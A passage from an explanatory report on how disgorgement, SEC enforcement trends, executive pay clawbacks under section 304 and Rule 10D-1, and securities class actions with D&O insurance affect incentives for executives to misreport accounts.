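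Its reasoning depends on the difference between damages, which measure what the victim lost, and disgorgement, which measures what the wrongdoer gained. In one of its examples, a Kentucky case from 1936, a man had opened a cave to tourists, and about a third of the cave lay under his neighbor's land. The neighbor couldn't get into the cave from his own property, so he lost nothing from the tours, but the court still made the man hand over a third of the profits. Courts of equity have traditionally given such gains to the person whose rights were violated rather than leave them with the wrongdoer.

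*Sripetch* matters for accounting cases because investors' losses can be very hard to prove. The manufacturer's false entry raised profit by $0.4 million and earned the CFO a $300,000 bonus, but it might barely have moved the share price. Before *Sripetch*, the federal appeals court in New York required the SEC to show a financial loss, so a CFO sued there could have argued for keeping the bonus because nobody had lost money. That argument is no longer available, but the SEC must still connect the bonus to the violation.

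The Court left several questions open. One is whether the SEC may keep money it can't practicably return to investors, which doesn't affect deterrence because the executive pays either way. Another is whether disgorgement covers violations that invade no investor's rights, which could matter for an officer charged only with poor record-keeping. Justice Thomas, writing alone, argued that disgorgement now requires a jury too, because Congress has turned it into a legal remedy separate from equitable ones. If the Court adopted his view, *Jarkesy* would matter much more, because a defendant could take almost any demand for money to a jury.

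### How many cases the SEC brings

The SEC's own releases give the totals for fiscal 2025 and 2026, and Legal 500 gives those for earlier years.

| Fiscal year | All actions | Standalone actions | Follow-on proceedings | Late-filing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 760 | 462 | 169 | 129 |
| 2023 | 784 | 501 | 162 | 121 |
| 2024 | 583 | 431 | 93 | 59 |
| 2025 | 456 | 303 | 69 | 84 |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 | 47 | 66 |

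A follow-on proceeding bars or suspends someone from the securities business because of an earlier conviction or injunction. The SEC reported 113 of these for fiscal 2026, but Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) divides that figure into 47 follow-on proceedings and 66 late-filing cases. By that count, follow-on proceedings fell by 32 percent. Legal 500 used the full 113 and read it as a 64 percent rise and a sign of pressure on individuals. It also counted the 66 late-filing cases separately, but they can't be additional, because the 113 and the other 235 cases already add up to the total of 348.

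In both 2025 and 2026, about two-thirds of standalone actions named at least one individual, which was roughly 200 cases in 2025 and 157 in 2026. The SEC described the 2025 figure as a 27 percent increase over 2024. If it was referring to the share rather than the number of cases, the 2024 share was about 53 percent, or some 225 cases, so the number of cases against individuals fell in 2025 while their share rose.

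The SEC said that nearly nine in ten standalone actions filed under its new leaders in fiscal 2025 charged individuals, compared with two-thirds in 2026. Part of the apparent decline may come from about 45 cases in 2026 against entities that allegedly filed false registration forms to pass as investment advisers. If none of those cases named a person, about 83 percent of the rest charged individuals.

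Few of these defendants are executives accused of falsifying accounts. Standalone actions also cover Ponzi schemes, insider trading and brokers' misconduct. King & Spalding's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that company reporting, auditing and accounting made up 10 percent of all actions that year, which would be about 46 cases. According to figures from the consultancy Cornerstone Research reported by Legal 500, less than 7 percent of standalone actions in fiscal 2026, or 16 at most, were against public companies or their subsidiaries. That was the lowest share since at least 2013.

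If 10 percent of the 2,757 large companies that Dyck and colleagues studied were committing fraud, as they estimated for an average year, that would be about 275 companies. Even if all 16 actions had concerned frauds of this kind, the SEC would have sued about 6 percent of those companies in the year. The fraud estimate is old and Cornerstone's count leaves out cases brought only against executives, so the true share could be quite different. But it would have to be several times higher before a dishonest CFO had much reason to expect a case in any one year.

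The SEC obtained 119 officer-and-director bars in fiscal 2025. It did not publish a figure for 2026 or the number of investigations it closed. The number of bars would be one of the more useful figures to report because the commission stresses individual accountability.

### Two readings of the decline

The SEC's leaders say they are bringing fewer cases on purpose. They say the previous commission pursued headlines and case volume, and they cite 95 actions since fiscal 2022 against firms that failed to preserve business messages sent through unofficial channels. Those actions produced $2.3 billion in penalties, but the SEC identified no direct harm to investors in them. The leaders also cite 13 cases about crypto registration and the definition of a securities dealer. They say the old leadership rushed out many cases before the presidency changed in January 2025, which would have left fewer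 for later. They want more fraud cases, which can take two years or longer to develop. In fiscal 2026 the enforcement division reviewed all its investigations, hired accountants and data specialists, and set up an office to search for suspicious patterns with what it calls "Super Intelligence" tools.

The SEC also created a unit for accounting fraud. Mondaq's *SEC Announces Dedicated Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit* (2026) explains that staff spread across headquarters and the regional offices used to handle these cases, which are among the hardest the SEC brings. Whether a company recorded revenue properly can depend on rebates, goods held in the seller's warehouse or estimates of how much of a contract it has completed, so a specialist team might well handle these cases better.

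Critics think the threat of SEC enforcement has weakened. Reuters counted the fewest enforcement actions since 1991 and the lowest monetary sanctions since 2008, not adjusted for inflation (*US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration*, The Straits Times, 2026). Many staff left, and the enforcement director resigned after six months. The new director, David Woodcock, says he is comfortable with current staffing and that "activity and effectiveness are not the same". Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Reuters expects to lead the Senate Banking Committee in 2027, said Congress would examine whether the SEC was protecting the public or working for "scammers".

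The law firm Gesmer Updegrove argues in *Prepare For Battle* (2026) that the drop in SEC enforcement goes beyond the usual change when the presidency switches parties. Standalone actions averaged 489 a year in Obama's last three full fiscal years, 474 in the corresponding years of Trump's first term and 465 under Biden. The 2026 total is about half of each of these averages.

The SEC's complaint about its predecessors explains only part of the fall. Even if all 108 of the cases it now regrets had been brought in fiscal 2023, removing them would account for only 41 percent of the drop from 501 standalone actions to 235, and they were actually spread over several years. The 2026 total is also arguably inflated by 45 near-identical cases over false registration forms.

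The claim that fraud cases take time is more persuasive. If it is right and the new unit has been building cases since August 2026, accounting actions should rise by fiscal 2028 or 2029. Enforcement against public companies was already low before 2026. Researchers at New York University and Cornerstone counted only three actions against them in the second half of fiscal 2025, the lowest for any half-year on record, according to Mint's *SEC enforcement actions plummet during Trump administration, research finds*.

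A CFO considering misreporting this December also has less to gain from the present lull in enforcement than it might seem from the figures. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty and, for some violations, ten to seek disgorgement. Commissioners appointed by a different president could therefore sue in 2031 over accounts falsified for 2026. One weak year should matter little to an executive who considers enforcement over a decade, but an executive who thinks mainly about this year's bonus may notice only the recent lack of cases in the industry.

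### Measuring what the threat prevents

According to Legal 500, the SEC calls holding individuals accountable "one of the Commission's most effective deterrents". The SEC's case counts can't confirm this, because a year with few cases might mean that few executives cheated or that few were caught.

Comparing years before 2025 also reveals little about deterrence, because the average number of standalone actions moved only from 489 to 474 to 465 across three administrations, too small a change to explain any large shift in how companies report. The survey of executives that Herbold describes covers 2018 to 2023, when enforcement was at roughly this level, and its list experiment implied that 12.4 percent of executives worked at companies that had committed fraud. If that noisy estimate is roughly right, this level of enforcement left plenty of fraud undeterred, but the survey doesn't measure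 how much more there would have been without enforcement.

A better test needs companies that face different threats at the same time. One could compare how often companies near an SEC office and companies several hundred miles away restate their accounts. Regional staff handled many accounting cases until 2026, so the nearby companies may have faced closer attention. Closer attention should expose more of the misreporting that occurs, so nearby companies ought to restate more often if nothing else differs. If they restate less often, deterrence must be strong enough to outweigh the extra exposure, unless companies near SEC offices are more honest for other reasons. They may be, because the offices are in large cities, where companies are also closer to big audit firms and financial journalists.

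The new accounting unit could help to settle whether the gap came from the SEC's staff or from city auditors. If the unit makes location matter less, the gap should shrink only if it came from the SEC's staff.

Researchers can also track the competitors of a company that the SEC has sanctioned. Suppose discretionary accruals fall from 3.0 to 2.4 percent of assets among the competitors, and from 3.0 to 2.8 percent at similar companies in another industry. The estimated effect of the case would be the difference, 0.4 percentage points. Any deterrence here would be general, because the competitors were not punished themselves. But their auditors may have reacted to the case by refusing estimates they would have accepted a year before. The competitors may also have been inflating their own figures to keep up with the sanctioned company's inflated profits, and stopped when they no longer had to.

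The SEC's resources offer a third source of variation. If a large fraud ties up a regional office for two years, or the office loses many of its staff, other companies in the region face less scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. If accruals rise at those companies and nowhere else, weaker enforcement is a plausible cause, provided the fraud wasn't itself a sign of trouble in the local economy. The effect would depend on whether executives know how busy the office is, and many wouldn't. Investigations that the SEC closes without announcing them can hardly deter anyone outside the company concerned. They could even embolden a CFO who falsified the accounts and learns that the SEC investigated and found nothing.

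None of these designs isolates personal liability. A nearby SEC office, a sanctioned rival or a busy investigator changes the chances of a company fine, a personal sanction, and the board finding out and dismissing the CFO, all at once. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to compare how competitors react when the SEC charges both a company and its CFO with how they react when it charges only the company. But the SEC is more likely to charge the CFO when the evidence of intent is strong, and those cases tend to be worse frauds that attract more publicity. A larger reaction among competitors could therefore come from the publicity rather than from the CFO's personal liability.

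The drop in enforcement since 2025 is much bigger than the earlier changes, which makes it the best chance in years to see whether SEC cases deter misreporting. Frauds that begin now may take years to surface, and a fall in restatements could mean that fewer people are looking for misreporting. Accruals and anonymous surveys don't depend on anyone being caught, so they should show any change sooner, though they have the faults described above. They still won't separate the effect of penalizing executives from the effect of penalizing companies, because cases against both have fallen at the same time. Separating the two would require a period in which the SEC kept suing executives at the old rate but stopped fining their companies. The SEC's current leaders say they favor something like that, but the number of cases against individuals would first have to recover.

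## Recovering executive pay after a restatement

Since late 2023, a listed company has had to take back part of an executive's bonus (a "clawback") if a restatement shows that the bonus was too large, whether or not the SEC brings a case. Under an older rule, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an executive can lose far more, but only if the SEC sues.

### Section 304 and whose misconduct counts

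Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies when a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct. According to Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose Misconduct Triggers SOX 304*, the CEO and CFO must then repay any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company published the false figures, and any profit they made by selling its shares in those months. The money goes to the company, but only the SEC can demand it.

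The SEC rarely used this power at first. *Where are the Clawbacks?* (Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson, 2020) traced its earliest use to 2007. In July 2009 the agency brought its first section 304 case against an executive it did not accuse of any other violation, seeking $4 million from a former chief executive of CSK Auto.

That case raised the question of whose misconduct must have caused the restatement, which section 304 does not specify. No appeals court decided the point until August 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled in *SEC v. Jensen*. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Supports Expansive Interpretation Of SOX 304* (2016), the court threw out a judgment in favour of Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, former officers of Basin Water, and sent the case back for a jury trial. It held that misconduct by the company is enough, even if the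 CEO and CFO took no part in it. The court also confirmed that the SEC can sue officers under Rule 13a-14 for certifying a false report as well as for failing to certify one (FindLaw, 2016).

Under section 304, a chief executive can lose a year's bonus if a controller invents sales, even if the controller hid this from the chief executive. The section does not apply to an honest mistake, such as a clerk misreading a shipping date, however large the error.

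### Rule 10D-1 and the company's duty to recover

The Dodd-Frank Act directed the SEC to drop the misconduct requirement, which it did in Rule 10D-1. The rule bars stock exchanges from listing a company that lacks a recovery policy. Companies had to adopt their policies by 1 December 2023 (*Clawback enforcement heterogeneity and the horizon of executive pay*, 2024).

The policy must cover all executive officers. The definition, quoted in Verdict's *SEC Expands Employer Cutbacks in Compensation for Erroneous Compensation Awards* (2024), includes the president, the finance chief, the controller and any vice-president in charge of a main division. Section 304 does not cover an executive such as Vince Macciocchi, who ran ADM's Nutrition segment, but the rule normally would.

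The rule also covers more kinds of restatement. A "Big R" restatement corrects an error that was material to accounts the company has already published. A "little r" restatement corrects an error that was too small to matter in any past year but would distort the current year if the company corrected it all at once. For example, a company that earns $100 million a year and has overstated profit by $1 million in each of the last eight years would have to take an $8 million charge to correct the whole error this year, so it revises the earlier years instead. Little r restatements are roughly three times as common as Big R ones, according to Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks*.

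Suppose a chief executive's contract pays a bonus of 3 percent of annual profit. The company reports a profit of $100 million and pays $3 million, then discovers that profit was $60 million and the bonus should have been $1.8 million. Under Rule 10D-1 the company must recover the $1.2 million difference, whether a dishonest controller, a careless clerk or an AI system produced the wrong figure.

| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
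|---|---|---|
| Who repays | CEO and CFO | All executive officers, including former ones |
| Trigger | Restatement resulting from misconduct at the company | Big R or little r restatement, whatever the cause |
| Pay at risk | All bonus, incentive and share-based pay from the 12 months after publication, plus profits from share sales | The excess part of incentive pay from the last three completed financial years |
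| Who enforces it | SEC | The company, which can lose its listing if it doesn't |
| Repayment in the example | $3 million, plus any profits from share sales | $1.2 million |

### Why repaying the excess does not deter

Returning the excess has the same weakness as disgorgement, because an executive who is caught only breaks even. If the chief executive in the example falsified the profit figure himself and faces a one-in-three chance of recovery, he can expect to keep $800,000 of the extra $1.2 million.

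Tax makes the rule slightly harsher than that. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* requires companies to compute the excess pay before tax. An executive who pays 40 percent in tax kept only $720,000 of the extra $1.2 million but has to return all of it. If he can't reclaim the tax, he ends up $480,000 worse off, and cheating loses money on average if the chance of recovery exceeds 60 percent. That threshold is still nearly twice the chance of detection that Dyck and colleagues estimated.

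Section 304 is more of a threat than recovering only the $1.2 million gain from misreporting, because it also takes the $1.8 million the executive would have earned honestly. Ignoring tax, misreporting is unprofitable on average when the chance of losing the whole $3 million exceeds 40 percent. If he could also lose $1 million in profits from share sales that year, which he would have made even with honest accounts, the threshold falls to 30 percent. But the SEC has to sue and win before he pays anything, so the chance of losing the money is well below the chance of detection.

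A clawback can still reduce the other penalties needed to deter misreporting. If the chance of being caught is one in three, the penalties needed to outweigh the $1.2 million gain are $3.6 million without a clawback and $2.4 million on top of one.

Rule 10D-1 covers pay that depends on a financial measure, including the share price, but not profits on shares that an executive already owned or on awards that vest only with time. These profits are among the gains that tempt executives most. If an executive inflates earnings to sell such shares at a high price, the company is unlikely to recover the profit under its recovery policy, but section 304 can require him to repay it if he is the CEO or CFO.

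The rule makes executives bear the repayment themselves by forbidding the company to indemnify them, or reimburse them for what they lose. The SEC reads this as a ban on company-paid insurance too, according to The D&O Diary's *Insurance Implications of the SEC's New Compensation Clawback Rules* (2022). National Law Review's *Has The SEC Conflated Indemnification And Insurance?* (2022) objects that the text of the rule never mentions insurance. An executive may buy a policy at his own expense.

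### Liability without fault

The SEC knew that the rule would take money from officers who had no direct role in an error. Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022) quotes the agency as saying that this fits the statute's purpose, which is to recover pay that the company should never have paid. On that reasoning, the chief executive in the example has no right to the extra $1.2 million, even though he is innocent.

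Dropping the fault requirement also makes recovery easier. The board does not have to prove what anyone knew, which is the hardest part of a fraud case. It only has to compare the bonus it paid with the bonus that the corrected figures would have produced. Executives who didn't prepare the accounts also have more reason to question suspicious numbers. For example, a head of sales whose bonus is based on company profit could lose part of it because of a false entry by the controller.

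Once an error is in the accounts, however, Rule 10D-1 gives an executive a reason to keep quiet about it. Pointing it out may cost him money even if he is innocent, whereas he could keep his bonus if recovery required misconduct. He may argue that the error is too small to require a restatement, and if the auditors agree, the company can correct it in the current year's accounts without recovering anything. Covering little r restatements leaves less room for this argument, but someone still has to decide which errors are large enough to require a restatement.

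In *Clawbacks*, Dunshee (2018) mentions research suggesting that executives subject to clawbacks are more likely to resist necessary restatements. She also reports that a seven-year study by Peter Kroos, Mario Schabus and Frank Verbeeten found the case against clawbacks overstated. But that study looked at how companies set pay, so it offers little evidence on whether executives resist restatements. Its main finding, according to the American Accounting Association, was that companies tied CFO bonuses more closely to accounting results after adopting clawbacks, but less so where the accounts were easier to manipulate. A board that can take back a bonus may feel safer offering a large one for hitting a profit target, but a large bonus also gives the CFO more to gain from misstating profit.

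SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented when the agency adopted the rule by three votes to two. Peirce (2022) argued that the rule should have covered only pay based on accounting measures and should have exempted small companies because they face disproportionate costs. Her first point has some force. A company can calculate exactly how a restatement changes a bonus based on profit, but if the bonus was based on the share price, it has to estimate what the price would have been had the accounts been right.

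### Companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily

Many companies had written clawbacks into their executives' contracts long before the SEC required it. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2012) compared 343 companies that had done so by 2009 with 1,840 that had not. The adopters later restated 11.9 percent of their annual accounts from before adoption and 1.3 percent of those from after it.

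Much of that fall would have happened anyway, because restatements were becoming rarer everywhere. Chan and colleagues therefore matched 254 adopters with similar non-adopters and gave each non-adopter an imaginary adoption date. Restatements fell by about 6 percentage points at the non-adopters, and by about 6 points more than that at the adopters.

Companies that adopted clawbacks had been at least as likely as other companies to restate beforehand. That doesn't fit well with the explanation that honest companies were more likely to sign up, a concern that also applies to the certificates some companies volunteered before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But a board that has just been through an embarrassing restatement may replace the CFO, improve its controls and adopt a clawback all in the same year. Restatements would then fall even if the clawback had no effect, and matching companies on size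 or past restatements can't rule that out.

Restatements may also have fallen because fewer errors were found. Misstatements in the sample took about 15 months to be discovered, so Chan and colleagues repeated the test without the final year and got the same result. They found that auditors charged adopters less and finished sooner, which could mean that there was less to correct or that the auditors checked less carefully. Investors reacted more strongly to adopters' earnings announcements, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Christensen and colleagues cite deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013) as finding a similar improvement in reporting.

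Chan and colleagues (2015) found that companies with clawbacks replaced some accrual manipulation with real earnings management, especially when executives had strong reasons to meet short-term targets. Cutting research spending, for example, does not lead to a restatement, so it can't trigger a clawback.

These studies provide limited evidence about Rule 10D-1, because most voluntary clauses allowed recovery only after misconduct. The clauses also varied in strength. In *Not all clawbacks are the same*, Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu scored the clauses' wording and found improvements at companies that had adopted strong ones.

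### How often executives repay

Boards almost never used their voluntary powers to recover pay. Christensen and colleagues examined 6,736 restatements from 2004 to 2019, of which 500 involved alleged misconduct. They could match only 15 restatements to a clawback by the company and 24 to one by the SEC. Even if all 39 involved alleged misconduct, executives would have repaid money in fewer than 8 percent of the misconduct cases. Most companies with a clawback policy and a restatement involving alleged misconduct recovered nothing.

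Some boards dismissed the executive instead, which avoids a lawsuit over how much pay to return. Christensen and colleagues found that clawbacks were less likely when the CEO or CFO had been dismissed. They also looked for signs that companies were quietly cutting pay after such restatements and found none.

This record is hard to reconcile with a large deterrent effect. If the threat of a clawback prevented half of all restatements, executives must have feared a penalty that almost nobody suffered. They may well have feared it in the early years, when no one knew how boards would behave. Christensen and colleagues suggest that any benefit could fade as managers learn that the threat is rarely carried out. It is at least as likely that other reforms made at the same time caused much of the reduction in restatements that Chan and colleagues attribute to clawbacks.

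Rule 10D-1 takes away most of the board's discretion, but recoveries are still rare. Gallagher's *Compensation Clawback Rules* cites the research firm Deep Quarry's finding that 50 companies disclosed in the first half of 2025 that they had analysed whether executives owed money, but only six disclosed a clawback. In the first half of 2024 there were two. In one of the 2025 cases, the department store chain Macy's recovered $600,000 in bonuses after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years.

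A low count doesn't prove that companies are evading the rule. The error may not have affected the measure that set the bonus, or the executives may have missed their targets even on the inflated figures. But a company can put bonuses outside the rule by tying them to goals it doesn't cover, such as opening a certain number of stores, or by leaving them to the board's discretion. Gallagher thinks large changes of this kind are unlikely but says nobody knows how far companies have redesigned their pay plans.

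### Early evidence on the mandatory rule

In a working paper covering 2019 to 2024, Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger studied the rule's first effects by comparing companies that had no clawback until the rule required one with companies that already had one. University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) reports that the newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner. The researchers had expected boards to protect executives by raising their pay or making less of it depend on performance, but they found neither. According to the University at Buffalo (2025), some companies tied more of the CEO's pay to measures that the clawback covers.

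The higher audit fees are the opposite of what Chan and colleagues found among companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily. Companies that had to adopt a clawback seem to have bought more checking, as one would expect if executives feared losing pay over honest errors. That checking may be the rule's main benefit, since it can catch mistakes and make fraud harder to hide even if the clawback itself deters no one.

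So far, though, the study shows that companies spent more on their accounts, and it is too early to tell whether they misreport less because, as Schonberger points out, restatements often take years to appear. The comparison group, companies with older clawbacks, had to accept the stricter no-fault terms at the same time, so the comparison probably understates the rule's effect.

Investors appear to have expected some benefit from mandatory clawbacks. *The Value Implications of Mandatory Clawback Provisions* (Bakke, Mahmudi and Virani, 2025) found that when the SEC announced its proposed rule, shares in companies without clawbacks rose 0.6 percent more than expected. Dambra and his coauthors found gains of 1 to 2 percent around later announcements. But some of these gains could reflect expected savings on undeserved bonuses rather than more honest accounts.

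### The SEC's proposal of November 2026

Lawyers have challenged the rule's legality in print, but not yet in court. Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025) quotes the statute, which requires recovery after a restatement due to "material noncompliance". That wording is hard to reconcile with applying the rule to little r restatements, where the original error was too small to be material in the year it occurred.

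On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to change what companies disclose about clawbacks, but not the recovery process. The proposal would remove the clawback check boxes from the cover of the annual report and require fewer details about how companies applied their policies. Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026) confirms that policies would still have to cover all executive officers, even though companies would generally publish pay figures for only the CEO and CFO.

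Less disclosure could still weaken the threat. A clawback at one company can deter executives at others only if they hear about it. The SEC and shareholders also need to know how a restatement affected bonuses to notice when a board has failed to recover money. The SEC considers the disclosures burdensome and of little use to investors. It is taking comments on its proposal until 19 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026). If the SEC publishes a final version in 2027, the changes will take effect on 1 January 2028.

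## Securities class actions and who pays the settlements

Investors can sue an executive whether or not the SEC does. In a securities class action, one lawsuit covers everyone who bought a company's shares while false statements were inflating the price. Settlements can be far larger than the SEC's penalties on individuals. The median settlement in the first half of 2026 was $18 million. Investors usually name the CEO and CFO as defendants alongside the company, but the company and its insurers pay nearly all of the money.

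### From a price drop to a settlement

Suppose the manufacturer's CFO books sales early for two years. The company then admits it, and its shares fall from $15 to $12. Investors who bought 4 million shares during those two years and still hold them have lost up to $12 million. Few would sue alone over a few thousand dollars, so a law firm sues for all of them and takes its fee from whatever it recovers. In suits filed in the first half of 2026, the median price drop was 23 percent, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026).

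Under Rule 10b-5, investors have to show that the defendants made a materially false or misleading statement with scienter, and that it caused their loss. Each investor must also have relied on the statement, but proving that for thousands of people would be unmanageable. Courts therefore presume that everyone who bought shares in an efficient market relied on the statement through its effect on the price. Defendants can try to rebut that presumption.

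Several law firms often file competing complaints within weeks. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires the judge to presume that the investor with the largest financial stake should lead the case, because that investor has the most reason to supervise the lawyers. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutions such as pension funds led 61 percent of the section 10(b) cases that settled in the first half of 2026.

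The defendants then ask the judge to dismiss the case. Before 1995, investors could sue with little evidence and look for more in discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Hopkins (2012) explains in *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices* that Congress wanted to stop these "fishing expeditions". Discovery now can't begin until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so investors must allege facts that raise a "strong inference" of scienter, as the 1995 Act requires, before they can see the company's documents. Appeals courts disagreed about what "strong inference" meant until 2007, when the Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* that the inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

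That is hard for an outsider to do. A complaint that shows only that December's revenue was wrong and that the CFO earned a bonus would probably fail, because most CFOs have bonuses and the error could be honest. The complaint could survive if a shipping clerk remembers telling the CFO that the goods were still in the warehouse, so the investors' lawyers look for former employees. Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* describes a suit in Connecticut over a company's "health intelligence platform", which former employees said had never existed. The judge let the case go ahead.

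Defendants moved to dismiss 96 percent of securities class actions between 2016 and 2025, according to data from NERA, an economic consultancy, reported in The D&O Diary's *NERA Securities Class Action Lawsuit Filings Declined in 2025* (2026). Out of every 100 cases with such a motion, investors dropped 21 before a ruling and judges ruled on 73. The judges dismissed about 45 of the 73 and let at least part of the other 28 continue. About two-thirds of the cases therefore ended at this stage, although investors could refile some of them.

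Most cases that survive end in a settlement, and the judge has to approve both the settlement and the lawyers' fee. In the first half of 2026, the median time to resolution was 3.7 years for settled cases and 1.5 years for dismissed cases. A CFO who falsifies accounts may therefore have changed jobs long before any settlement is paid.

### How many cases and how much money

NERA and Cornerstone Research publish the standard figures on securities class actions. NERA's 2026 figures come from Mondaq's *Federal Filings Rise in the First Half of 2026* (2026), and Cornerstone's 2025 figures come from its *Securities Class Action Filings* and *Securities Class Action Settlements*.

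| | NERA, 2025 | NERA, first half of 2026 | Cornerstone, 2025 | Cornerstone, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 207 | 118 | 207 | 121 |
| Cases related to AI | 17 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Settlements | 79 | 40 | 74 | 39 |
| Median settlement | $17.3 million | $18 million | $17.3 million | $20 million |
| Average settlement | $40 million | $54 million | $40.6 million | $56.4 million |

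The two firms' identical totals for 2025 are a coincidence. NERA counts only federal cases, and it counts suits over the same facts separately if they are in different regions, until a court combines them. Cornerstone includes some state cases and counts parallel suits once. NERA has since revised its 2025 figure to 205.

By NERA's count, investors sued about 3.8 percent of listed companies in 2025. Of the 105 cases that ended in the first half of 2026, courts or investors dismissed 65, or 62 percent, and the other 40 settled. The average settlement is three times the median because a few very large settlements raise the average.

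Even a large settlement usually covers a small part of what investors say they lost. Cornerstone Research found that the median settlement under Rule 10b-5 in 2025 was 6.5 percent of the losses that investors could plausibly have claimed. Investors in smaller cases recover a larger share, with a median of 22.9 percent from 2016 to 2024 where those losses were below $25 million. At that rate, the manufacturer's investors would recover about $2.7 million before lawyers' fees.

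Most securities class actions have little to do with falsified accounts. In 2025, only 34 of 197 federal cases made accounting allegations, down from 57 the year before and the fewest since tracking began, according to Cornerstone Research's *Accounting Class Action Filings and Settlements*. More cases alleged that the company had missed its own earnings forecast. That complaint appeared in 43 percent of the 2025 cases counted in *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation*, by Flores, Starykh and Velikova.

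Accounting cases produced a disproportionate share of settlement money in 2025, just over half. Counts of new cases miss some of them, because in 54 percent of the accounting cases that settled that year, investors added an alleged breach of accounting rules after the first complaint. The median settlement in cases that involved a restatement was 78 percent lower than in other accounting cases, which is surprising because a company that restates has admitted that its figures were wrong. This may be because restating companies tend to be smaller and a restatement doesn't prove that anyone knew about the error.

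A growing share of cases concerns what companies say about artificial intelligence. Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related cases in the first half of 2026, including seven about AI development and five about data centres. The 15 cases made up 13 percent of the main category of filings but 73 percent of the fall in market value that Cornerstone measured. Few seem to involve accounting allegations. In 2025, cases about AI, cryptocurrency and shell companies together made up about eight of the 34 accounting cases, so at least half of that year's 16 AI cases made no accounting allegation. It is too early to say how such suits will end. Of the 65 that NERA has counted since 2022, courts had dismissed or investors had dropped 16, and only four had settled, according to Mondaq (2026).

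The fall in SEC enforcement could also reduce private suits. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, told Cornerstone Research (2026) that private litigation sometimes rides on the "coattails" of SEC cases. But total filings rose from 93 in the second half of 2025 to 121 in the first half of 2026, and AI cases account for only 11 of the 28 additional filings. The drop in accounting cases fits his warning better, though fewer scandals would also cause such a drop.

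### How the executive avoids paying

Companies protect their executives first through indemnification, which means paying their legal costs and liabilities. Most large U.S. companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law lets a company pay an officer's settlement if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests. The company can also pay his lawyers during the case, provided he promises to repay the money if he is later found not to be entitled to it.

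The company insures most of this cost through a directors' and officers' (D&O) policy. A typical policy has three parts. Side A pays executives' costs directly when the company can't, for example because it is bankrupt. Side B reimburses the company for indemnifying them. Side C covers the company's own liability in a securities suit.

Large companies buy this cover in layers from several insurers. Suppose a company bears the first $2 million of any claim and has three $10 million layers of insurance above that. It settles a class action for $18 million after spending $4 million on its defence. The company pays $2 million of the $22 million total, the first insurer pays $10 million, and the second pays the remaining $10 million. The third insurer and the CFO pay nothing. If the defendants had spent another $10 million preparing for trial, they would have used up the third policy too, and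 any further cost would have fallen on the company or its executives.

Directors and officers (D&O) insurance policies exclude deliberate fraud, but in most of them the exclusion applies only after a court has reached a final judgment that the person committed fraud. A settlement contains no such finding, so the insurer pays on a CFO's behalf even if his emails make his guilt fairly obvious.

The exclusion therefore gives almost everyone a reason to settle. Suppose an innocent CFO sees a 10 percent chance that a jury will wrongly find him liable for fraud and award $12 million. His expected personal loss from going to trial is $1.2 million, or less if he doesn't have $12 million, while a settlement within the policy limits costs him nothing. A guilty CFO faces a greater risk at trial. The investors' lawyers also have a reason to avoid a trial, because proving fraud could release the insurers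 from paying. They would then have to collect from the company, which may be in financial trouble, and from whatever the CFO owns.

Some sanctions, such as prison, officer-and-director bars and clawbacks under Rule 10D-1, are much harder for executives to pass on to their company or its insurers. The SEC normally requires people who settle to promise not to seek insurance or indemnification for civil penalties, and most policies exclude fines. Courts have often refused to let people insure against having to give up illegal profits, but the rules vary by state and depend on who received the profits. The SEC also considers indemnification for violations of the Securities Act of 1933 contrary to public policy, although insurers routinely pay settlements of claims under that Act.

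### What individuals pay

Others therefore pay almost all of M, the money penalty in the expected-sanction formula, when it takes the form of a class action settlement. Hopkins puts the average personal contribution of directors and executives at about 0.4 percent of total settlements. On an $18 million settlement, the individual defendants would together pay $72,000, slightly less than the penalty ADM's former CFO paid the SEC.

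The 0.4 percent figure is rough because Hopkins gave no source for it and was writing in 2012. It is also an average, and presumably many executives pay nothing while a few pay a great deal. Gary Winnick, who founded the telecommunications company Global Crossing, contributed $55 million to its settlement, one of the largest sums an individual had ever paid. He had made more than $730 million by selling shares before the company collapsed, so even if he had known he would have to pay, he would have kept over 92 percent of it.

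Hopkins cites law professor John Coffee's 1986 argument that personal costs this low may not outweigh what managers gain from misreporting. The investors' lawyers have little reason to seek more of the managers' own money. Lawyers' fees and expenses came to about 27 percent of settlements in 2025, and a dollar from an insurer adds as much to the fee as a dollar from the CFO. Insurers also pay faster and with less argument than an executive who may have to sell his house.

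### Shareholders paying shareholders

If executives don't pay, shareholders mostly do. They bear the company's part of a settlement directly and the insurers' part through premiums. The recipients are also current or recent shareholders, which critics call the circularity problem.

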